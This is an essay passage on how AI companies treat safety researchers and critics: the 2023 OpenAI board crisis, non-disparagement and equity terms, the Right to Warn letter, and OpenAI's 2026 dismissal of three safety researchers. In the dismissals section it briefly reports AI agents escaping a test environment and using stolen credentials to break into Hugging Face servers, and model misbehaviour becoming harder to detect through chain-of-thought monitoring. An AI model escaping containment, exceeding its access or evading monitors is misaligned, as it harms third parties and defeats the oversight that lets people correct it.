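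They should have to show how, though. The invented company's launch carries a 1% risk of disaster, which four weeks of work would remove. Suppose a careless rival is preparing a model with a 3% chance of causing an equally bad disaster. Launching on time is safer overall only if waiting would lose the company a better than one-in-three chance of stopping the rival's launch. Four weeks seems unlikely to make that much difference. A rival that comes second will often launch anyway, perhaps sooner than it had planned, and the public then bears both risks.

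The best reply to the argument is that a lead makes people safer only if the company is willing to give up some of it for safety. A company that is three months ahead can take four weeks to finish its tests and still be ahead. A researcher who asks for those weeks is asking to use the lead for the purpose that supposedly justified it. If managers treat every such request as a threat to the lead, the company takes all the risks of racing without gaining the safety benefit. Each of its competitors can also use the same argument to justify racing.

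Anthropic gave up some of its lead when it held back Mythos Preview, so the reply doesn't prove that careful companies never do this. But outsiders have reason to watch whether companies keep their promises. *Artificial Guarantees*, a critical list from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, contrasts Anthropic's stated intention not to advance the most capable AI with its later announcement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence".

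Some careful companies might still lose influence by waiting alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that, without a common regulatory minimum, a few motivated companies adopted stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards. This supports the claim that developers differ in how careful they are. It also suggests a common rule as an alternative to racing, since a rule that applied to everyone would bring the cost of waiting in the example closer to $5 million than to $50 million.

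### Helen Toner's paper

The most public dispute of this kind took place in November 2023 on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Her case differs from that of a safety researcher employed by OpenAI because she was responsible for overseeing the chief executive and could vote to fire him.

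In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she had written with colleagues on how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they promise. It proposed "costly signals", statements or actions that will harm the sender if it doesn't follow through. One of its case studies compared two AI companies. OpenAI had published a long document on the risks of GPT-4, but the paper argued that the company's earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed that document. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar, and the paper credited it with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

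In other words, a director of OpenAI had praised its competitor for accepting the kind of loss in the four-week example.

Altman reprimanded Toner over the paper. According to Futurism, which cited an email that The New York Times had seen, he complained that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended it as an academic paper, though she reportedly told the board that she wished she had phrased some of it better.

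Altman had a point that a director's words carry weight, and a regulator or journalist could easily quote them against the company. But people take directors' opinions seriously because they expect directors to know the company and judge it honestly. If directors were never allowed to compare it unfavourably with a competitor, people would have no reason to trust their praise.

Sutskever also disliked the paper, even though he worked on safety himself and had just begun to co-lead the superalignment team. In October 2025 he testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he could not recall what Toner had criticised, "but I recall it was praising Anthropic". He had thought the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He had talked to Altman about removing her from the board, and had supported the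 idea at least once.

He was relying on a two-year-old memory, and OpenAI's lawyer was asking the questions. Still, it is striking that he recalled the compliment to the rival but not the safety criticism.

By one account, Altman went further than discussing it and set directors against each other to force Toner out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* attributes this to a report in The New Yorker, based on a source familiar with the events.

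### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner said in an interview the following year that matters had come to a head after her paper appeared (Fortune, 2024). By then, she said, all four directors who fired him had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them.

The dispute over the paper may have helped trigger the removal, but the directors gave broader reasons. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Toner testified that there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She had learned about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge's live coverage of the trial. McCauley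 spoke of "repeated crisis events" and doubts about whether the board could trust Altman, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Some of the strongest complaints came from Altman's executives. In a 52-page memo to the independent directors, Sutskever had accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time, later testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so the two accounts were not entirely independent. Sutskever later conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge and called the board's process "rushed".

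Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees then signed a letter calling on the board to resign and bring Altman back, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. The board reinstated Altman four days after removing him. Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo, who had also voted to remove Altman, kept his seat.

The letter is weak evidence that staff rejected safety concerns. The crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares, and they had received little explanation of why the board had acted. Murati had complained about Altman herself but wanted him back because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that nobody could trust the board's process. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company. Even a safety researcher could see the board's action as helping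 a less careful company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had supported Altman's return because otherwise her colleagues would probably go to Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman told the jury that the whole affair had been miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and denied that the board had fired him for lying. He had been willing to return only if the old directors left and a new board "would work with me". This could mean that he wanted a board that wouldn't challenge him, or it could be the least a chief executive would need after being fired without warning.

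OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. O'Brien and Hadero reported that the firm thought the directors had acted in good faith and within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The New Yorker later reported that the firm had released no written report, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed the evidence.

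According to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. OpenAI responded by pointing to the review. Toner's account and the finding about safety seem to conflict, but they could both be true, because directors can stop believing what a chief executive tells them about safety checks without thinking that any particular product is dangerous.

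According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. The trial therefore did not settle who was right. Musk owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI called the suit an attempt to strengthen that company.

### Anthropic's place in the dispute

Suspicion of Anthropic on this board began earlier. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Simon Willison quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's founders had asked the board to push Altman out before they left OpenAI. People who knew that story may have seen a second attempt to remove him, by a director who had just praised Anthropic, as a continuation of the first.

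After the removal, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that other directors, particularly Toner, were much more supportive, CTech reported. Toner publicly disputed his account, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Particle News' *Musk suit reveals 2017 plan to fold OpenAI into Tesla*, a brief digest of the court documents, describes messages suggesting that OpenAI's leaders feared the board might transfer the company's intellectual property to Anthropic. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". This secondhand account is about as close as the dispute came to an accusation of treason.

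The suspicion lasted for years, and at Sutskever's deposition OpenAI's lawyer asked him about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. People who work on AI safety form a small community, and many of them could be linked to a rival company in a similar way. Such a connection might be a reason to ask a director about conflicts of interest, but it is very weak evidence of why Toner voted as she did.

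The same lawyer asked Sutskever about a meeting held after Altman's removal. OpenAI's executives had told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer makes sense if the mission is to ensure that AI benefits humanity, because a company can fail at that so badly that the world would be better off without it. An executive who thinks the mission depends on OpenAI staying ahead would hear a director siding with the competition. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

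## Confidentiality, equity and exit agreements

AI companies limit what their employees can say, which projects they can see, when they can sell their shares and sometimes where they can work next. Most of these rules apply to all employees, and companies would want many of them even if they employed no safety researchers. But the rules can affect a safety researcher more than most of her colleagues, because any complaint she makes is likely to depend on confidential information and to matter to people outside the company.

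### Controls on information

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids an employee from revealing what she learns at work, and it usually still applies after she leaves. Suppose a researcher resigns because her company cut a test from three weeks to four days. If she has signed only an NDA, she can tell a journalist that the company takes too many risks, but she can't mention the test, so she seems to have strong feelings but no evidence.

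A former OpenAI employee, commenting on the 2024 forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, counted confidentiality agreements among the biggest obstacles to criticising AI companies over safety, because they cover anything a critic saw inside the company. The employee also cited the companies' informal power. A company might lose interest in joint research with a critic, make life harder for the critic's colleagues, or become "stricter about enforcing confidentiality policies with you". If a rule is so broad that most people sometimes break it, a manager can punish a critic just by enforcing it.

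Companies also restrict access to projects so that a thief who gets into one employee's account can't take everything. But a safety researcher may need to look across several projects, because a model's training, test results and release plans can each seem harmless on their own. If she asks to see a project that isn't hers, a suspicious manager may think she is collecting material to leak. A manager can also use access rules to shut out a critic without firing her or admitting a disagreement.

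When confidential information leaks, a company may search its records for who opened the document and who has been talking to outsiders. A safety researcher is likely to turn up in that search because she reads many test reports and may know people at outside evaluators. Investigators can reasonably question her, but they should expect the search to turn up safety researchers who leaked nothing.

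Publication review is a milder restriction. The company reads an employee's paper before publication and can ask for changes, delay it or refuse permission. A reviewer may catch a paragraph that gives away a training method. But a paper that reveals a weakness in the company's model could be commercially sensitive, embarrassing or both, and a reviewer who works for the company may have reason to block it in either case. Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators published because they were worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

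### Pay in shares

Technology companies often pay their staff largely in shares or share rights that vest over time, meaning employees earn them by staying. For example, a company might grant a hypothetical researcher shares worth $2.4 million, vesting over four years at $50,000 a month. Her contract has a one-year "cliff", so she receives no shares for the first twelve months, then $600,000 worth at once. If she loses her job in month eleven, she leaves with no shares.

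After three years, she has $1.8 million in vested shares and $600,000 in unvested shares, valued at the original share price. If the price has risen fivefold, the unvested shares are worth $3 million, and she would lose them by resigning or being fired. That gives her a strong reason not to annoy anyone. Vesting isn't aimed at critics, though, since a colleague who resigned for unrelated reasons would lose just as much.

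Employees own their vested shares, but may need the company's permission to sell them if the shares don't trade on a stock exchange. The former employee who complained about confidentiality had sold all their OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with the evaluator METR's work. They would have sold sooner, but could do so only occasionally, and OpenAI had not let them donate the shares.

Anthropic warned in May 2026 that any transfer of its stock without the board's approval was "void", according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Axios also reported that most startups require such approval for common stock. Companies have ordinary reasons for wanting to know who owns them. But a board that decides case by case could approve one former employee's transfer and refuse another's, so it could use this power against a critic more easily than it could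 use a vesting schedule.

### OpenAI's exit documents

OpenAI went much further. From at least 2017, it asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. According to excerpts in the *Canaries* post, the clause covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Signatories also promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might suffer if they broke it. *Canaries* estimates that more than 500 former employees may have signed.

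They also read a clause about interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as a ban on anything that might hurt its finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, argued that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing those relationships. They conceded he might be right.

The early agreements could not threaten anyone's equity, because OpenAI was then only a nonprofit and its staff had none. One former employee explained that people employed after 2019 could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign. The invented researcher would stand to lose the $1.8 million she had already earned as well as the $600,000 still to come. In two cases the news site Vox examined, the documents expired after seven days, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

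Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 and resigned in 2024 after gradually losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle very powerful AI responsibly. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

On 17 May 2024, the same week that the heads of the superalignment team resigned, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms of the exit agreement. She wrote that it banned criticism for life and that even acknowledging its existence was a violation (quoted in Willison, 2024). According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

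Sam Altman answered the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published documents that included incorporation papers from April 2023 with Altman's signature. Gizmodo thought they suggested that he did know. The signature proves that he approved papers containing the power, but not that he read the relevant clause or knew how his staff were using it. Either explanation reflects badly on a chief executive, though not knowing would be closer to carelessness than to lying.

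On 23 May the company reversed its policy. It told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The ban remained only where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The company also promised to remove the ban from its standard exit papers, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

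Some former employees received release emails that lifted only parts of the agreement. One wanted to announce their release but was still bound not to mention the original promise, so they asked the personnel department for permission. When the *Canaries* post appeared, only five people had said publicly that OpenAI had released them, so the post asked every former employee who was free to speak to say so. If enough of them did, readers could draw some conclusions from the silence of the rest.

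It is hard to know how many people the agreement silenced. The former employee who had sold their shares had signed it, but could not recall the financial penalties affecting any decision and had assumed reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. They thought signing had probably had some effect, because they wanted a reputation for keeping their word. OpenAI says it never carried out the threat to vested equity. But the threat could still have deterred people from speaking, and those it frightened most were the least likely to discuss it on a public forum.

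OpenAI gave these documents to departing staff in general, so they are poor evidence that it distrusted safety researchers in particular. But they show that it was prepared to threaten pay that people had already earned to prevent criticism, including from those who had no complaint when they left.

The dispute then reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share dealing. On 1 July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about a formal complaint against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. Heise's *OpenAI* reports that they alleged staff needed the company's approval before contacting a federal authority. If true, this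 is more serious than the ban on criticism, because an employee can go to a regulator without disclosing anything to the public or a competitor.

Iowa senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August and asked for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had approved those requests. A low number would have been ambiguous, since staff who feared the company would have been unlikely to ask.

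### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

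All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The group is too small to compare the two companies, but the anonymous signatures suggest that OpenAI's reversal had not reassured everyone there.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the company itself. The letter asked companies to commit to four things:

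- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation against critics through their vested pay
- a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise
- a culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets are protected
- no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

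Companies would find the fourth request the hardest to accept. The signatories agreed that nobody should reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to take concerns to the public. A company could object that an employee who loses an argument will often conclude that the process has failed. The independent organisation in the second request is probably the best answer, because it could judge whether the company had dealt with the concern.

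An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). OpenAI had also created a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously. The hotline partly met the second request, but it was internal and didn't take concerns to regulators or independent experts.

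Platformer found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer accepted that the agreements might explain the lack of detail. Even so, colleagues who already suspect a critic of seeking attention can easily take this vagueness as confirmation. The company could settle the matter by letting the critic describe the evidence to someone independent.

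### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in mid-2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He acknowledged that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and wrote that the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June.

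OpenAI threatened to take away equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign its exit agreement. Under a typical severance agreement, an employee is offered extra money in exchange for a promise, and if she refuses, she loses only the extra money.

McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to mention it, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". A critic replied that this seemed "a straightforward lie", because the agreements the critic had seen explicitly forbade people to mention the non-disparagement terms. A later critique, summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, cites former employees who say the same. In a follow-up, McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had offered secret agreements, and said that everyone could now talk about having signed one, though Anthropic would still honour its own obligations,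 for example under mutual agreements. The episode counts against Anthropic's candour, and Anthropic had little to gain from being vague about the details when it had already publicly criticised its own practice.

Complaints at Google DeepMind have been about non-competes, which forbid employees to join a competitor for a set time after leaving. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some senior researchers had to take a full year of "garden leave", when they are paid but don't work. Google defended the terms as standard. Nando de Freitas, who used to work at DeepMind, publicly advised people not to sign such contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*, though refusing is harder for someone who needs the job than for a famous researcher.

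A researcher who takes a paid year off keeps her income, but AI changes so quickly that her skills could be out of date when she returns. The required year off also makes her threat to leave less convincing, and Hirschman thought that managers listen to critics partly because those critics might leave. The effect on safety work depends on how broadly the company defines a competitor. A researcher who could go straight to a university or a nonprofit evaluator would still have a useful alternative, even if she had to wait to join a rival company.

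California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce non-compete agreements. OpenAI's exit agreement nevertheless listed "non-competition" among the obligations a former employee could be liable for breaking.

### The terms in 2026

Companies rarely publish their employment contracts, so outsiders know more about the companies' promises than about the contracts' current wording. OpenAI promised in May 2024 to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, and Anthropic made the same promise a few weeks later. Reports of year-long non-competes at DeepMind appeared in April 2025. A researcher can't learn from these promises and reports what she would have to sign if she resigned in December 2026, so she would do well to ask for the exit papers before taking the job.

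OpenAI's and Anthropic's shareholder agreements have long restricted share transfers, according to The Next Web. This changed for Anthropic on 18 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Current and former employees and consultants, officers, and directors other than the founders could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $28 billion at that Friday's closing price of $88.30. More shares become available for sale on set dates over the following year.

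Fixed dates for selling shares give a company less room to favour or punish individuals than case-by-case approval does. An employee who has sold enough shares to live on has less to fear from losing her job. Colleagues with large unvested grants have more to fear, and they can now check every day how much money they would lose by leaving.

Before its initial public offering, Anthropic considered requiring all employees to sell shares through trading plans with preset schedules, to avoid suspicions of insider trading, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Such a plan could help an honest critic. If a researcher sold shares in March and publicly warned about a model in April, colleagues might accuse her of selling before she drove the price down. She could answer that her plan had set the sale date months earlier.

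### What the need for secrecy can justify

The strongest reason for secrecy is to prevent theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and may be able to remove its safeguards. A company that takes danger seriously should limit who can reach the weights, record who does, and investigate when something goes missing. Many safety researchers would ask for these controls. But a former employee who tells a newspaper that a launch was rushed hasn't leaked the weights, so the risk of theft is no reason to forbid criticism.

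Some technical details are dangerous to publish. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to culture a pathogen, the company should stop her from publishing the prompt, and she would presumably agree. It has a much weaker case for hiding that the model gave such an answer, at least once it has had time to fix the fault. It is less clear whether the company should allow publication when a test reveals a new ability, because an attacker could learn what to try from the result alone. A short delay is reasonable then, and so is telling a regulator or an independent evaluator before the public.

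Trade secrets justify confidentiality about training methods and unreleased products, as even the Right to Warn signatories accepted. They may also justify a short non-compete for an employee whose memory would help a rival as much as any document would. However, a training method can lose its value within a year or two, and an observation that managers ignored a failed test is not a trade secret in any useful sense. An NDA that treats training methods and such observations alike protects the company from embarrassment as well as from competition.

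A share offering gives a company another reason for confidentiality. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had filed a draft registration with the SEC, and said that it had not yet set the number or price of the shares and that the notice was not an offer to sell them. US securities law restricts how a company may promote its shares before an offering. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* points out that this "quiet period" binds the company but not the reporters and bloggers who write about it. The company may reasonably ask staff to be careful about public statements that investors could mistake for its own. Insider-trading rules also give it reason to stop people from passing important unpublished results to friends who might trade on them. But a quiet period is temporary, unlike OpenAI's lifetime ban on criticism. The SEC also has rules against agreements that discourage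 people from approaching regulators, so a company can't use securities law to justify keeping its staff away from the SEC.

None of these reasons supports taking back vested pay from a critic, or forbidding people to mention that they have promised to keep quiet. Forbidding them to mention the promise is particularly harmful because it misleads everyone else. If 500 people leave a company and none of them criticises it, outsiders will think better of the company unless they know that all 500 had agreed not to criticise it.

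Non-disparagement agreements are easiest to justify as private settlements, where a manager and an employee could each damage the other's reputation and would both rather be paid or left in peace than keep quarrelling. There is little to object to in a dispute over, say, an unpaid bonus, if both sides make the promise freely and can disclose that they made it. But if the dispute was about a dangerous model, the public has the most interest in hearing the employee's side and had no part in the settlement. An exception for concerns about risk would let the employee raise them and leave the rest of the agreement in place.

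## Dismissals for alleged leaks and misconduct

When a company dismisses a safety researcher, it usually cites something she did with a document, an inbox or a colleague, and hardly ever her opinions. She may reply that the company wanted to remove a critic and looked for a rule she had broken. Both accounts can be true, because a manager can use a real breach to dismiss a critic when he would only have warned a friend. A useful test is whether the company would also have dismissed an employee who did the same thing but had never objected to anything.

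### A test for retaliation

No one can test directly whether a company would have dismissed a less outspoken employee, but five kinds of evidence help to answer the question: the timing of the dismissal, whether a written rule existed, how the company treated other employees, documents from the time, and whether the company's explanation stayed consistent.

The timing of a dismissal can be misleading evidence of retaliation when the employee's job is to object. People usually look at timing first, and a dismissal two days after a critical memo looks worse than one two years after it. But if a researcher sends a critical memo every six weeks, any dismissal, whatever the reason, will come within six weeks of one. Timing is better evidence when the company knew about the misconduct for months and acted only after an objection.

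A rule should be in writing before the employee acts, and specific enough that she could have known she was breaking it. "Do not send test logs outside the company without a director's approval" is specific enough, unlike "Handle sensitive information with care."

How the company treated other employees who did similar things is probably the best evidence of why it dismissed someone, and the hardest to get. If ten employees sent similar logs and only the critic lost her job, the log is unlikely to be the whole reason. The cases do have to be similar, though, because a company can fairly treat a deliberate leak more harshly than a careless one.

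Documents from the time, such as a request for permission, a record of who opened a file, or an earlier warning, are better evidence than anything either side writes after newspapers report the story.

An honest explanation also tends to stay the same, though it may become more detailed as an employer learns or discloses more. Added detail isn't suspicious in itself, but it is more suspicious when an employer replaces one reason with another.

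The company holds most of this evidence and may have decent reasons to keep it private, such as to protect other staff's privacy or keep the leaked information secret. Its silence doesn't prove that it is hiding the real reason for the dismissal. But it can't expect outsiders to take its word, especially when the dismissed person has replied in detail.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), the newspaper did not name them at first, then cited anonymous sources to identify them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October the three gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the groups that oversee safety at the company. They wrote that they had not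 told the press about the dismissals.

All three had worked on AI safety elsewhere. Korbak came from Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their experience prepared them well for working with outsiders, but their ties to a competitor, an evaluator and a government would also give a suspicious manager reasons to question their loyalty. No public evidence shows that OpenAI held those ties against them.

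At OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a model's misbehaviour from the text it writes while working through a problem. Korbak had also investigated why such misbehaviour had become harder to detect in the company's Astra-class models. Wang helped lead the programme that wrote safety cases, and coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a petition that used the term.

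The petition followed an incident that OpenAI revealed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the break-in, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was their technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

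On 12 September Sam Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI similar to an employee's. A few weeks later the company dismissed the man who had been dealing with the evaluators.

### The reasons the three say they heard

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that a security guard then took Korbak's badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was "the way I communicated with METR". He says nobody told him which message or conversation was at fault, and he received nothing in writing.

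Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denies sharing any. He had been trying to get AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

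Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with no sign of whom they were for. When she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she says, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. The case has no obvious connection to evaluators.

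In the letter, the three also respond to two rumours. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about how hard it might be to monitor OpenAI's newest model. They deny being its source, and point out that the story damaged their efforts to reach an agreement between companies. The other rumour they had heard was an allegation about a shared memo meant for the board. They call it a mistaken assumption, and write that OpenAI never raised it with them.

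In the letter, the three say that they acted within the company's norms at the time, that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and that their former colleagues now have to guess what is allowed. On social media, Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Accusing a company of punishing people under rules it tightened after they acted is different from accusing it of using the rules to get rid of critics. The first practice is unfair, but the company may sincerely believe what it says about the people it punishes, whereas the second involves lying about its reason. The evidence for the first accusation is better, though much of it comes from the people making it.

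### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first told The Wall Street Journal that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". A spokesperson later described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once.

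OpenAI responded publicly to the letter on 9 October, saying it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to a statement quoted in The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). If that is right, the three researchers left their most serious misconduct out of the letter, and its readers are judging them on lesser charges.

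The company also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader praised the three researchers' safety work and denied that the dismissals were retaliation, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI says it sent the memo to staff on 7 October, the day before the letter became public.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI would not tell TechCrunch which policies the three had broken. OpenAI has also spoken about them mostly as a group, so "a pattern of misconduct" could mean that all three broke rules repeatedly, or that one did so repeatedly and the others once each. The difference matters a good deal to the three, who will be looking for jobs.

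### What the evidence supports about the three

The timing is consistent with both retaliation and an honest search for a leak. All three had posted on X in September about safety or about pacing AI development, according to CNBC, and two had helped outsiders investigate the company's worst public failure. However, The Information's story appeared on 1 September, and a company that searched its records afterwards would naturally look at people who worked on monitorability and might find other breaches that it would otherwise have missed. OpenAI has not described its investigation this way, so this is only a possibility.

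Support for pacing alone can't explain why OpenAI chose these three, since 394 of its employees had signed the petition. Wang was more closely associated with the idea than most of them, but a company that wanted to punish people for this opinion could have found supporters in more powerful jobs.

OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the researchers describe policies that people were still working out during the investigation. A dated copy of the policy on dealing with METR would largely settle the disagreement. The research leader's memo makes OpenAI's position a little awkward, because in it the leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that OpenAI should set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Perhaps the leader meant only to endorse the general ideas, or perhaps the rules were vague in places but clear about whatever the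 three did.

No public information shows how OpenAI treated other employees. Korbak was almost certainly not the only employee who communicated with METR during the investigation, and it would help to know whether OpenAI examined the others' messages as closely. Balesni says senior people supported his work. If they knew what he was sharing and kept their jobs, that would count heavily in his favour.

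Wang's account should be the easiest to check. It implies at least two requests to the IT department, a record of when she opened the email, and a message to the executive, who presumably knows whether she sent it. Dismissal looks far too harsh if the records show that she opened one sensitive email and confessed a few minutes later, but her explanation fails if they show that she opened many over several weeks.

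OpenAI has given the same basic reason throughout, the mishandling of sensitive information. Its added claims don't contradict its first statement, which already mentioned "accessing" information as well as handling it. But its public statements are harder to reconcile with what the researchers say it told them in private. If OpenAI had found several violations by Korbak, it is odd that it mentioned only METR and gave him no details. There may be an innocent explanation, since lawyers often advise employers to say as little as possible in such meetings. Balesni has invited OpenAI to raise any specific concerns with the three directly, and predicted that it would not.

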